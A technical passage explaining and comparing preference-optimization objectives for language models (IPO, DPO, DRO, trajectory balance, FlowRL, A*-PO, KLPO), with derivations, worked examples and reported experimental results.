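The guarantee that IPO fits win rates depends on the sampling condition. Suppose the dataset has only C–A and A–B pairs, in equal numbers. The two remaining targets no longer conflict, so the fit matches both and puts C 0.462 above B. The win rates against the responses in that dataset would still put C only 0.421 above B. The guarantee is also lost when developers pair a human-written answer with a model's, or the best of several samples with the worst. Hu and colleagues note that pairs in which the same response appears twice can be left out, because they add only a constant to the loss.

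If the network can set every response's probability freely, the loss is a quadratic function of the logits, the unnormalized log-probabilities. Azar and colleagues prove that only one policy minimizes the loss if μ and π_ref give nonzero probability to the same responses; otherwise many policies can reach the minimum. For log-linear policies, whose logits are linear in the weights, *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* shows that fitting IPO is ordinary linear regression, which is not true of DPO.

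### Two responses and a certain preference

Take two responses, with y₁ always preferred to y₂ and with μ and π_ref both uniform. Half of y₁'s opponents are y₁ itself, against which it scores one half, so its win rate is 3/4. The win rate of y₂ is 1/4. The tilted policy is

π*(y₁) = exp(0.75/β) / [exp(0.75/β) + exp(0.25/β)] = σ(1/(2β))

IPO gives y₁ a probability of 0.512 at β = 10, 0.622 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1, while DPO gives it a probability of 1 in all three cases.

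The same calculation works for less certain preferences. The table gives the probability of y₁ at the exact optimum of each loss:

| p(y₁ ≻ y₂) | IPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 | DPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.574 | 0.800 | 0.507 | 0.535 |
| 0.99 | 0.620 | 0.990 | 0.512 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.512 | 1 |

If the true preference is 0.8 but the dataset contains a single label for y₁, each method fits the last row instead of the second. At β = 10, this mistake changes IPO's answer by half a percentage point and DPO's by more than 46 points. DPO responds to β when the preference probability is 0.99 or less, so it fails only when preferences in the data are unanimous or nearly so.

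### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses from a few fixed actions without a prompt. In the three-action problems, the policy had one logit per action. They trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

The dataset D1 has one comparison for each pair of actions: y_a beats y_b, y_b beats y_c, and y_a beats y_c. DPO converged to always choosing y_a at every β tested, while IPO kept appreciable probability on all three actions when β was large. With a uniform reference, IPO's exact solution at β = 1 gives y_a, y_b and y_c probabilities of 0.448, 0.321 and 0.230. Apart from relabelling the actions, the only other possible outcome with one comparison per pair is a cycle in which each action wins once. Both losses then leave a uniform reference unchanged, by symmetry.

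D3 was meant to show the opposite problem, an action that never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drove the probability of y_c to zero at every β, while IPO lowered it only gradually as β fell. However, the printed dataset can't produce this result, because it contains only y_a beating y_b and y_b beating y_a, so neither loss has any gradient on the logit of y_c. Adding one comparison that y_c loses to y_a would give the pattern they describe. With a uniform reference and β = 1, IPO's exact solution would then give y_c a probability of 0.233, and DPO's optimum would give it zero. The problem is still realistic, because in a small dataset of long texts most responses appear once, and those that lose their only comparison have no wins.

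The last experiment used four actions and a uniform reference. Each entry below is the probability that the row's action beats the column's, and the final column is the win rate against a uniform μ:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.498 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.378 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.438 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.688 |

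The first three actions form a cycle, and y₄ beats each of them 75 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, Azar and colleagues found that IPO chose y₄ and DPO chose y₁. They attributed DPO's choice to the 0.99 skewing it toward y₁.

The 0.99 can't be the whole explanation. If every pair appears equally often, the rewards that minimize the DPO loss must reproduce each action's total expected wins, and an action with more wins always gets a higher reward. So the exact DPO optimum also ranks y₄ first, with a reward about 0.85 above that of y₁, and at β = 0.1 it gives y₄ nearly all the probability. Holliday and colleagues restate a 2009 theorem with the same implication: if every voter ranks every candidate and the reference is uniform, DPO and the Borda count produce the same order. The reported choice of y₁ probably came from a small or uneven sample of labels, or from incomplete training. The experiment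 is therefore weak evidence that the two objectives rank different responses first, and the case for IPO rests on unanimous labels, where the algebra is clear.

IPO's advantage also shrinks as β does. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) adapted the three-action problem to use graded preferences, where the policy matching people's choices has probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. DPO and IPO both put all their probability on the first action at β = 0.00001, and both returned to the reference at large β. Bounding the reward keeps β effective, but it does not preserve variety when β is tiny. Azar and colleagues left experiments on language models to future work.

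### What a fixed margin leaves uncorrected

A loss of zero on a labelled pair means that

log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] = log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] + 1/(2β)

so a perfect fit multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by e^(1/(2β)), whatever they were before. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, draw the consequence. If the reference favors the loser by more than this factor, the trained policy still makes the loser more likely. At β = 0.1 the factor is 148, so a loser that was 1,000 times as likely as the winner is still about seven times as likely after a perfect fit. Gaps of that size arise easily in long responses, since over 100 tokens a difference of 0.07 per token in log-probability is enough.

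Reference models often give the rejected reply a higher probability than the preferred one. Chen and colleagues tested ten of them on the test set of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between chatbot replies. The models gave the preferred reply the higher probability in only 45.5 to 46.7 percent of pairs. Length explains part of this, because preferred replies tend to be longer and every extra token lowers the total probability. Correcting for length raised the range to 49.5 to 52.9 percent, which is close to chance. But IPO's loss uses the uncorrected probabilities, so the lower figures apply to it.

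DPO's exact optimum has no such limit when a label is one-sided, but training runs stop long before reaching it. When Chen and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, it had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the misranked training pairs by the time validation loss was lowest.

A misranked pair is not necessarily a failure if the aim is to fit the tilted policy, which should keep preferring a response that the reference strongly favors over one with a slightly better win rate. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. If the aim is to rank every pair correctly, they suggest a larger margin or one that varies with the reference's error on each pair. A larger margin means a smaller β, which weakens the penalty everywhere, while a varying margin would generally lose the equivalence with win rates.

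Because the margin is fixed, IPO also changes the policy on pairs that need no correction. If the reference already prefers the winner by the right amount, its loss on that pair is still 1/(4β²), and training raises the winner's odds further. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, neither IPO nor DPO can improve the policy on prompts where the reference is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference is already optimal.

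## Learning the normalizer as a value function

REBEL, GVPO and IPO all need at least two responses to the same prompt, but much of the feedback on deployed chatbots is a user's thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer. There is no second response to subtract, so β log Z(x) stays in the equation. Richemond and colleagues designed DRO for such data. They argue that single ratings are far more plentiful than comparisons, which usually come from paid raters, and that comparisons get harder to make as models improve because both responses are good.

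DRO trains a second network alongside the policy. This network reads the prompt and outputs one number, V(x), and the two networks together minimize

L(π, V) = E_{y∼μ}[( r(x,y) − V(x) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) )²]

averaged over prompts. The reward can be 1 for thumbs up and 0 for thumbs down, or any other score. The loss is the log-ratio identity with V(x) standing in for β log Z(x).

Nothing in the formula tells V to equal β log Z(x), but it has to at the joint optimum because the policy's probabilities add up to one. If the loss is zero, every response in the data satisfies

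π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / exp(V(x)/β)

If the data cover every response the reference policy can produce, we can sum both sides over y. The left side sums to 1 and the right side to Z(x)/exp(V(x)/β), so V(x) = β log Z(x) and π is the tilted policy. We can therefore train the two networks without a constraint linking them.

Before that point, the best V depends on the current policy. For a fixed π, the loss is quadratic in V(x), and setting its derivative to zero gives

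V^π(x) = E_{y∼μ}[ r(x,y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ]

This is the free constant c from Zhang's derivation of the variance loss. REBEL and GVPO in effect estimate it from several responses to one prompt. DRO has only one response per prompt, so its V network has to generalize, predicting a prompt's value from the scores of responses to similar prompts.

### What a wrong V does to the policy

V looks like the baselines that reinforcement learning algorithms subtract from the reward, which leave the average gradient unchanged. Gradient descent on the loss moves the policy's weights in the direction

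E_{y∼μ}[ (r(x,y) − V(x) − β · log-ratio) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

and V contributes −V(x) · E_{y∼μ}[∇log π(y|x)]. If the responses come from π itself, this expectation is the gradient of Σ_y π(y|x), which always equals one, so V has no effect on the average step. DRO's responses come from a fixed dataset, where the expectation is generally not zero. Removing V or misestimating it then changes the direction in which the policy moves.

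If the policy has one logit per response, the expectation of ∇ log π(y|x) under the data distribution μ is μ(y|x) − π(y|x) for each response. A V that is too low by δ therefore adds a push of δ · (μ − π), which moves the policy toward μ. The error makes each recorded response seem better by δ, so it adds a push to make that response more likely, even if the response is bad. A V that is too high pushes the policy away from μ.

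In the three-response example, with β = 1 and unlimited data from the reference policy, we can hold V fixed and solve for the policy that minimizes the loss:

| Fixed V | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no V) | 0.509 | 0.172 | 0.318 |
| 0.9 (average reward) | 0.469 | 0.114 | 0.417 |
| 1.143 (β log Z) | 0.433 | 0.096 | 0.471 |
| 1.3 | 0.400 | 0.084 | 0.516 |

The reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without V, C gains less than half of what it should. The average reward, a natural baseline in reinforcement learning, is still too low and leaves the policy too close to the data. Setting V to 1.3 makes the policy overshoot.

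Richemond and colleagues bound this error. Let π_V be the policy that minimizes the loss for a fixed V, and let V̂ be the best value for that policy, from the formula for V^π above. Then for every response

|log(π_V(y|x)/π*(y|x))| ≤ (2/β) · max_{y′} |(V̂(x) − V(x)) · (1 − π_V(y′|x)/μ(y′|x))|

With V fixed at 0.9 in the example, V̂ is 1.075 and the bound is 0.38, while the largest actual error is 0.18, for B. The first factor is zero if V is correct for the policy it produces. The second is zero where the policy matches the data, and it can be very large for a response that is likely under the policy but rare in the data. The same error in V also matters ten times as much at β = 0.1 as at β = 1. Because the bound depends on π_V, it can be used to explain what can go wrong but gives no guarantee before training.

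Off-policy data also change the penalty. Expanding the square shows that DRO penalizes the squared log-ratio of the recorded responses, which has the same gradient as the usual KL penalty only if the responses come from the current policy.

A single constant could replace the V network if β log Z(x) were the same for every prompt. The best constant for a given policy is the average of V^π(x) over prompts. In practice, prompts vary in difficulty, so a shared constant is too low for easy prompts, where it keeps the policy near the data, and too high for hard ones, where it pushes the policy away from whatever responses the dataset contains.

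### DRO-V and its 2024 test

DRO-V, the practical version of the method, trains on a fixed dataset without generating text. At each step, it draws a batch of records and computes r − V − β · log-ratio for each. If the result is positive, the score was higher than the two networks together predict, and the update raises both V(x) and the probability of the response; if it is negative, the update lowers both. The exact gradient for the policy has an extra factor of β, which Richemond and colleagues divide out because they suspect that the loss is otherwise badly scaled between the two networks. This has no effect at β = 1, the value in their main runs.

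They tested DRO-V on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with scored responses, using T5 models of 770 million (Large) and 3 billion (XL) parameters that could already follow instructions. They compared it with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), another method for single rated responses, which they describe as assuming the same normalizer for every prompt in a batch. Google's PaLM 2 model judged the answers to five sets of 1,000 test prompts and preferred DRO-V's to KTO's 63.4 percent of the time with T5-Large and 57.5 percent with T5-XL. The gap with T5-XL was smaller when each method was compared with the starting model, which DRO-V beat 81.5 percent of the time and KTO 78.2 percent.

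The comparison does not isolate the effect of V. KTO needs binary labels, so Richemond and colleagues marked a response as good if its score was above the batch average, while DRO-V used the scores themselves. Some of DRO-V's lead may come from this difference, since scores carry more information than binary labels. Neither method was trained on real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the data that motivated DRO.

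An ablation with T5-Large bears more directly on V. Each entry is the percentage of wins over the starting model after 10,000 training steps:

| | Single value for the batch | Multiple values |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| Shared network | 57.6 | 55.5 |

Letting V vary within the batch gained 4.5 points with separate networks and nothing with a shared one. Separating the networks gained much more, 15 to 21 points. Richemond and colleagues also tested DRO-P, which has no V network and instead minimizes the variance of the residual across a batch of different prompts, which amounts to refitting one constant for each batch. DRO-P beat the starting model but was weaker than DRO-V. T5 and PaLM 2 are long out of date, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

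### Path consistency and trajectory balance

The equation behind DRO is older than language-model alignment. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, derived it for agents that take a sequence of actions and receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. Let s be the current state, a an action, and s′ the state that follows. Without discounting of later rewards, the optimal policy and its value satisfy

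V(s) − V(s′) = r(s,a) − β · log π(a|s)

for every action, including those the optimal policy would rarely take. Nachum and colleagues also proved the converse: a policy and a value function that satisfy the equation everywhere must both be optimal.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an action is the next token. Summing the equation over a whole response cancels the intermediate values. The value after the last token is zero, which leaves V(x) = r(x,y) − β log π(y|x). Adding β log π_ref to the reward turns the randomness bonus into a KL penalty and gives DRO's equation. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes Trust-PCL, an earlier algorithm with this form of penalty that learned from off-policy data using the consistency of values and probabilities along any path.

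The 2017 algorithm, path consistency learning (PCL), trains both networks to minimize the squared difference between the two sides of the equation over segments of a path. Because the equation holds on any path, PCL can reuse earlier attempts stored in a replay buffer. The standard actor-critic method of the time also trained a policy and a value network, but its value network had to track the average reward of a changing policy, and the method could learn only from fresh samples.

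Nachum and colleagues also merged the policy and value networks into one that outputs a number Q(s,a) for each action. The policy is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/β), and V(s) is β log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/β). This seems to conflict with DRO's ablation, where sharing parameters between the policy and value was harmful. One possible reason is that adding a constant to all of a pretrained language model's logits leaves its predictions unchanged, so pretraining doesn't make their overall level represent a value. Training it to do so may disturb the predictions.

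A separate line of research reached the same loss through generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. These models build an object piece by piece, such as a molecule from fragments, and aim to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given positive score R. *Trajectory balance* (2022), by Malkin and colleagues, introduced a loss over the whole construction. When there is only one way to build each object, as with text written from left to right, it reduces to

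( log Z(x) + log π(y|x) − log R(x,y) )²

with log Z(x) as a trainable quantity. If R is π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), this is DRO's loss divided by β².

Earlier GFlowNet losses compared neighboring steps, so the reward signal had to propagate back to the first decisions one step at a time. Trajectory balance assigns credit to every step at once, but its gradients can be noisier because each depends on a long sample. PCL allows a compromise by using shorter segments, which depend on fewer sampled steps but require a value for each unfinished response where a segment starts or ends.

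### Learned normalizers in reasoning training

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied trajectory balance to models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before an answer. They present it as an alternative to reward maximization, which tends to settle on one way of solving a problem. But the target is still the tilted policy, so the real contrast is with reward maximization that has little or no KL penalty.

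FlowRL's normalizer is a small three-layer network that reads the language model's internal representation of the prompt. The log-ratio sums over every token, which made the original loss unstable on long responses, so Zhu and colleagues divide the log-ratio by the response's length |y|. They also rescale the rewards within each group of eight responses to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and reweight responses from slightly older versions of the policy. On six mathematics benchmarks, FlowRL raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average accuracy to 48.4 percent, compared with 43.3 for PPO and 38.3 for GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL scored 35.6, PPO 32.0 and GRPO 32.5. Without the reweighting, FlowRL's score on the smaller model fell to 26.7, so the method depends heavily on correcting for stale samples, even though the original equation's exact solution does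 not depend on where the samples come from.

Dividing by length also changes what the method converges to. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, work out the policy that has zero loss:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( |y| · (r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)) )

If all responses have the same length, this is the tilted policy at temperature β/|y|. FlowRL uses β = 1/15, so with 1,000-token responses the effective temperature is 1/15,000 and the penalty almost disappears. If lengths vary, log Z(x) no longer cancels between responses, which makes long ones more or less likely for reasons unrelated to their reward. Because length multiplies the exponent, even modest differences in length could matter a lot at an exact optimum, though a run of a few hundred updates probably stops far from that optimum. Liu and colleagues consider the distortion mild because lengths vary only modestly within a group.

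They mainly criticize the learned normalizer. They replaced its output with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.6 to 36.2 percent. They conclude that the network contributes almost nothing, because it starts from random weights and has only a few hundred steps to learn, while the policy starts well trained.

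FlowRL's reward scaling could also explain the result. Once the rewards in each group average zero, the best log Z(x) for the current policy is minus the average per-token log-ratio, which starts at zero for every prompt. The scaling has removed the prompt's average reward, which is the main thing the network could have learned. The noise was also small compared with the rescaled rewards, which have a standard deviation of 15 after being multiplied by 15. In addition, FlowRL's samples come from a recent version of the policy, where an error in V has little effect on the average gradient. The experiment therefore shows that FlowRL doesn't need its network, but it is weak evidence about DRO, which trains on old data with one response per prompt.

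Instability is a stronger argument against the network. In a public log of a FlowRL run, Liu and colleagues found gradient norms of at least a million in 55 of 421 steps, while GRPO and their own method, GFlowRL, had none. In their runs, FlowRL also failed to converge on 30-billion and 235-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. GFlowRL, which trained on both, replaces the network with the group's average of r/β minus the log-ratio, computed from the samples and treated as a constant.

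GFlowRL reached 40.9 percent accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 35.6 percent for FlowRL, but the change of normalizer may account for little of this gain. GFlowRL also clips extreme residuals, and without the clipping it scored 37.0 percent. It used 16 responses per prompt, while the FlowRL figures match those that Zhu and colleagues obtained with eight.

In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) had also dropped the value network, but for a system that relies much more on off-policy data. Some processors continuously generate and score responses while another trains the policy on a shared buffer of them, so neither process waits for the other. A group average replaces log Z(x), so the loss is the same centered sum of squares as GVPO's. They used about 20 responses per prompt to limit gradient noise. On the TL;DR summarization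 task, training was about five times as fast as with asynchronous DPO.

The loss allows old responses, but recent ones worked better. The win rate on TL;DR was 0.67 when 40 percent of the samples came from the latest batch, 0.82 at 50 percent, and 0.80 at 60 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that off-policy training works as long as the mix includes enough recent samples.

### The learned value as a measure of difficulty

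A learned V can do something that a group average cannot, which is to give an estimate for a prompt before the model has answered it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, use this to choose what to train on. In their method, PACED-RL, rewards are 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one, and the reference is the policy π_old that generated the current responses. The formula for the best V then becomes

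V^π(x) = p(x) + β · KL(π_old‖π)

where p(x) is the probability that π_old answers the prompt correctly. Since one training step barely changes the policy, the second term is tiny. Kim and colleagues measured its average over prompts throughout training and found that it stayed below 0.004, while p(x) ranges from 0 to 1. The value network's output is therefore an estimate of the success rate.

This holds only because the policy stays close to π_old, far from the tilted policy. For 0/1 rewards, the true normalizer is Z(x) = 1 − p(x) + p(x) · exp(1/β), where p(x) is the success rate. At β = 0.05, the setting in PACED-RL, β log Z(x) is 0.965 for a prompt with a success rate of 0.5 and 0.885 for one with a success rate of 0.1. If a network learned the exact normalizer, its output would be high for both prompts, making both appear easy. The useful signal comes from the best V for the current policy,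 which Kim and colleagues call the optimal partition function.

PACED-RL applies the estimate in two ways:

- Before each step, it estimates the success rate of every prompt in the dataset and trains on those closest to 0.5. If the model always succeeds or always fails on a prompt, all of its responses get the same reward and there is little to learn from comparing them. Scoring all 40,000 or so prompts takes 0.035 seconds with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, out of about 308 seconds for a training step.
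- It keeps a small buffer of correct responses and gives priority to prompts where the predicted and observed success rates differ most. Replaying these also gives the value network more practice where it is least accurate.

Kim and colleagues compared average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, using two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math:

| Method | 1.5B | 7B | Responses generated, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
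| GRPO | 29.1 | 37.2 | 1 |
| FlowRL | 27.1 | 36.5 | 1 |
| LILO | 31.2 | 40.1 | 4 |
| PACED-RL | 32.1 | 40.1 | 1 |

LILO also trains on prompts with success rates near 0.5, but it finds them by answering four times as many prompts as it needs and discarding the rest. PACED-RL matched or beat it with a quarter of the responses. Removing the replay buffer lowered the smaller model's average from 32.1 to 30.2, so prompt selection accounts for only part of the gain.

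The estimates are rough. Their correlation with observed success rates stayed above 0.5 after about 20 steps. In a harder test, Kim and colleagues gave the network pairs of problems that differed only by a small edit, which made one more difficult. The network rated the edited problem as harder in 65 to 70 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The estimates were accurate enough to sort a large dataset, though all the tests used problems with checkable answers and models of at most 7 billion parameters.

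PACED-RL also outperformed a version of FlowRL that replaced the network with a group average, and that version outperformed the original FlowRL. But Liu and colleagues found that minimizing the group variance directly barely improved on the untrained model, so the evidence for replacing the network with a group average is mixed. The findings about the learned network are easier to reconcile, because PACED-RL's loss uses the raw 0/1 rewards, from which the network can learn each prompt's success rate, while FlowRL subtracts the group's average reward before the network can learn from it.

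## Computing the normalizer from samples or in closed form

A value network has to learn V(x) while the policy trains, and it may not learn it in time. But Z(x) is also the mean of exp(r(x,y)/β) over reference responses, so we can estimate it from samples. Draw N responses y₁, …, y_N from π_ref, score them and compute

V̂(x) = β log[ (1/N) · Σ_i exp(r(x,y_i)/β) ]

The estimate is too low on average because the logarithm is concave, but the bias disappears as N grows. The required N depends mostly on β.

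In the three-response example, a response contributes π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) to Z, so its share of Z is its probability under the tilted policy. At β = 1, C accounts for 47 percent of Z and A for 43 percent. At β = 0.1, C accounts for more than 99.9 percent, although the reference policy produces it only a fifth of the time. The probability that eight draws include no C is 0.8⁸ = 0.17. If the draws are five As and three Bs, V̂ at β = 0.1 is 0.953, while the true value is 1.839. The target for each log-ratio is (r − V̂)/β, so this error raises every target by 8.9 and makes the target probabilities about 7,000 times too high. At β = 1, the same draws give 0.729 instead of 1.143, and the target probabilities are only 1.5 times too high.

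This problem gets worse when the high-reward response is rarer. If the reference policy produced C once in a thousand attempts and A still half the time, C would account for 98 percent of Z at β = 0.1, but eight draws would miss it 99 percent of the time.

For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, Matrenok and colleagues derive the error of a large sample:

standard deviation of V̂ ≈ (β/√N) · √(exp(σ²/β²) − 1)

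At β = σ, 100 samples give an error of about 0.13σ. The same accuracy takes almost 800 samples at β = σ/2. At β = σ/10, the exponential is exp(100), which is why the sample size given earlier is so large.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the only unknown in Z(x) is the reference policy's success rate p. At small β, V(x) is close to 1 + β log p, so underestimating p by half raises each target by only log 2. The estimate fails badly when none of the samples is correct, because V̂ is then 0 while the true value may be close to 1.

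### A*-PO: one estimate before training

Brantley and colleagues build their method, A*-PO, on this estimate. It has two stages:

1. Before training, draw eight responses to each prompt from the reference policy, score them, and compute V̂(x).
2. During training, draw one response to each prompt from the current policy and minimize (β · log-ratio − [r − V̂(x)])².

V(x) depends on the reference policy and the reward but not on the current policy, so it only has to be estimated once per prompt. GRPO's baseline is the current policy's average reward, which needs a new group of responses on every pass. Over the 25 passes in the main experiments, A*-PO generates 33 responses per prompt (8 to estimate V(x), then one per pass), while GRPO generates 50 even with groups of two. Estimating V(x) also needs no gradients, so it can run on fast inference software.

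Brantley and colleagues prove that this procedure approaches the tilted policy's average reward without any special exploration. They assume that the model class contains the tilted policy and that the reference policy solves every prompt with probability at least some v > 0. The part of their error bound due to V̂ shrinks as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. This part also grows with the square root of exp(1/β) − 1 or of 1/v, whichever is smaller. At small β, 1/v is smaller, so the success rate on the hardest prompt is the limiting factor.

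The experiments depart from this theory by using two temperatures, β₁ = 0.5 to compute V̂ and β₂ = 0.001 in the regression. Suppose one of the eight reference responses is correct. Then V̂ is 0.29 at β₁, whereas using the regression's temperature, β₂, would give 0.998. The target log-ratio for a correct answer becomes (1 − 0.29)/0.001, or about 700. No policy can come near that if correct answers start with an eighth of the probability, because their total probability can grow at most eightfold. β₂ times the log-ratio is negligible beside the reward unless the log-ratio reaches the hundreds, so in practice the update is almost an ordinary policy gradient with V̂ as a fixed baseline for each prompt. The experiments are therefore good evidence about the two-stage design but weak evidence about fitting the tilted policy.

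They trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 62.8 percent on the MATH500 test before training:

| Method | Training hours | Peak memory (%) | KL from reference | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 | 92.8 | 0.133 | 74.4 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 77.8 | 0.172 | 73.2 |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 98.8 | 0.124 | 74.6 |
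| A*-PO | 11.0 | 76.6 | 0.078 | 76.2 |

The hours include A*-PO's first stage. Its lead in accuracy is within the sampling error of a 500-question test, and at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters A*-PO was level with the other methods or slightly behind the best. The saving in time is clearer. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and contexts of 16,384 tokens, A*-PO took 49 hours, PPO 88 and GRPO 90, and their average accuracies on four sets of competition problems were 21.6, 21.5 and 21.0 percent. When a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded, PPO scored 55.0 percent and A*-PO 50.8.

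Accuracy on MATH500 rose with N and leveled off at about eight samples. It also improved as β₁ fell from infinity, where V̂ is the average reward of the samples, until β₁ reached 1/8. As β₁ approaches zero, V̂ approaches the best reward in the sample, which is too optimistic. The samples can also be used to find prompts that the reference policy never solves. Dropping every prompt with eight wrong answers cut training time by 28 percent, with no loss of accuracy.

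### The mean reward as a shortcut

Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models with a simpler substitute for the normalizer. In each round, the current policy π_t writes a group of responses to every prompt, and the group's mean reward r̄ takes the place of β log Z(x):

( β · log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − [r(x,y) − r̄] )²

To see what this leaves out, average the log-ratio identity over responses from π_t. The left side becomes −β · KL(π_t‖π*), and rearranging gives

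β log Z(x) = average reward + β · KL(π_t‖π*)

The shortcut drops the KL term. At large β the resulting error is small, because the term is roughly the variance of the reward divided by 2β. In the example at β = 1, this approximation gives 0.245, and the actual gap between 1.143 and 0.9 is 0.243. At small β, the dropped term can make up most of β log Z(x). The prompt with a success rate of 0.1 in the previous section has a mean reward of 0.1, but its β log Z(x) is 0.885 at β = 0.05.

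Because r̄ is too low, every target log-ratio is too high. In the example, a policy that matched all three targets would have probabilities adding up to 1.275. No such policy exists, so least squares has to compromise. Xu and colleagues solve for the compromise exactly, using a special function called Lambert W. Their solution is equivalent to

log(π/π_t) = (r − r̄)/β − (λ/β²) · π/π_t

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each log-ratio falls short of its target in proportion to how much the response's probability has grown. In the example λ is 0.175, so C's log-ratio falls 0.365 short of its target and B's only 0.067. The result is (0.469, 0.114, 0.417), the policy that the previous section obtained by fixing V at 0.9.

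Xu and colleagues also show that this policy maximizes the usual penalized reward minus a further penalty, (λ/2β) · χ²(π‖π_t), where

χ²(π‖π_t) = Σ_y π_t(y|x) · (π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) − 1)²

Because of the square, the penalty falls mainly on responses whose probability rises many times over. It is strongest when correct answers are rare. At β = 0.05, one round of the exact tilt raises a prompt's success rate from 1 percent to more than 99.99 percent, while the mean-reward version, under the formula above, raises it to 38 percent. The mean-reward version reaches 90 percent from a starting rate of 10 percent, and from 50 percent the two versions give practically the same result.

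This caution is useful when samples are few. Suppose the success rate p is 1 percent, β = 0.05, and each response in a group of 16 gets a baseline estimated from the other 15. If none of the 15 is correct, the target log-ratio for a wrong answer is 0 whether the baseline uses the sampled log-mean-exp or the mean. If one is correct, the target is −17.3 with the log-mean-exp and −1.3 with the mean, so one correct sample changes the first target 13 times as much. Xu and colleagues find that the sampled normalizer needs a group of at least about 1/p responses, which would be 100 here.

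In their experiments, training with the sampled normalizer was highly unstable and could collapse even at a much larger β than the mean-reward version used. The mean-reward version trained steadily. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged between 17.6 and 19.6 percent on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, depending on β, compared with 13.8 for GRPO. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, it scored 44.0 percent and GRPO scored 32.2. Both methods made 16 updates on each batch of responses, which is hard for GRPO. GSPO, a variant of GRPO that corrects for stale samples over whole responses, scored 44.0 on the larger model but 13.8 on the smaller one. Ordinary policy gradient with fresh samples scored 18.5 on the smaller model, within the range of the mean-reward results, but took 4.6 times as long per token.

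These results are compatible with A*-PO's use of a sampled log-mean-exp, because A*-PO computes it at β₁ = 0.5. With one correct answer in eight, that gives 0.29, which is much closer to the mean reward of 0.125 than to the 0.998 obtained at the regression's own temperature.

### Restoring the KL term with one response

Zhang keeps the KL term but replaces the unknown π* with the current policy. If μ is the policy that generated the data, which also serves as the reference, the intercept is the free constant from the derivation of the variance loss:

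c(x) = average reward under μ + β · KL(μ‖π)

In statistics, profiling means minimizing over a quantity that is not of interest in itself, so c(x) is the profiled intercept. It starts at the mean reward, which the Kimi shortcut also uses, and reaches β log Z(x) only when π reaches π*.

With one response per prompt, the estimate is c = r − β · log-ratio, which makes the residual exactly zero. This is the problem with groups of one described in the discussion of GVPO. The log-mean-exp estimate instead returns r, so the target log-ratio is zero and training pulls the policy back toward μ.

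Zhang's method, KLPO (KL-regularized policy optimization), avoids the problem by applying the regression to single tokens. Let s be the prompt plus everything written so far, and a the next token. KLPO replaces the reward with the advantage of a, which is the change in expected final reward from choosing a and sampling the rest from μ. The advantage averages to zero over tokens sampled from μ, so the average-reward term vanishes and the intercept is β · KL(μ(·|s)‖π(·|s)). The model outputs a probability for every next token, so we can compute this KL directly by summing over the vocabulary, without sampling a second response.

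That leaves the advantage, which would normally take a value network to estimate. Zhang proves that the final reward R can replace it if the update direction is

Σ_u (R − β · ℓ_u) · [ ∇log π(a_u|s_u) − Σ_v μ(v|s_u) ∇log π(v|s_u) ]

where u runs over the positions in the response, v over the vocabulary, and ℓ_u is the log-ratio of the single token a_u. The bracket averages to zero over the tokens μ might have chosen at s_u. Adding any number that depends only on s_u to R therefore leaves the average update unchanged, so we don't need to know the expected reward at that point. The luck in the rest of the response adds noise but no bias.

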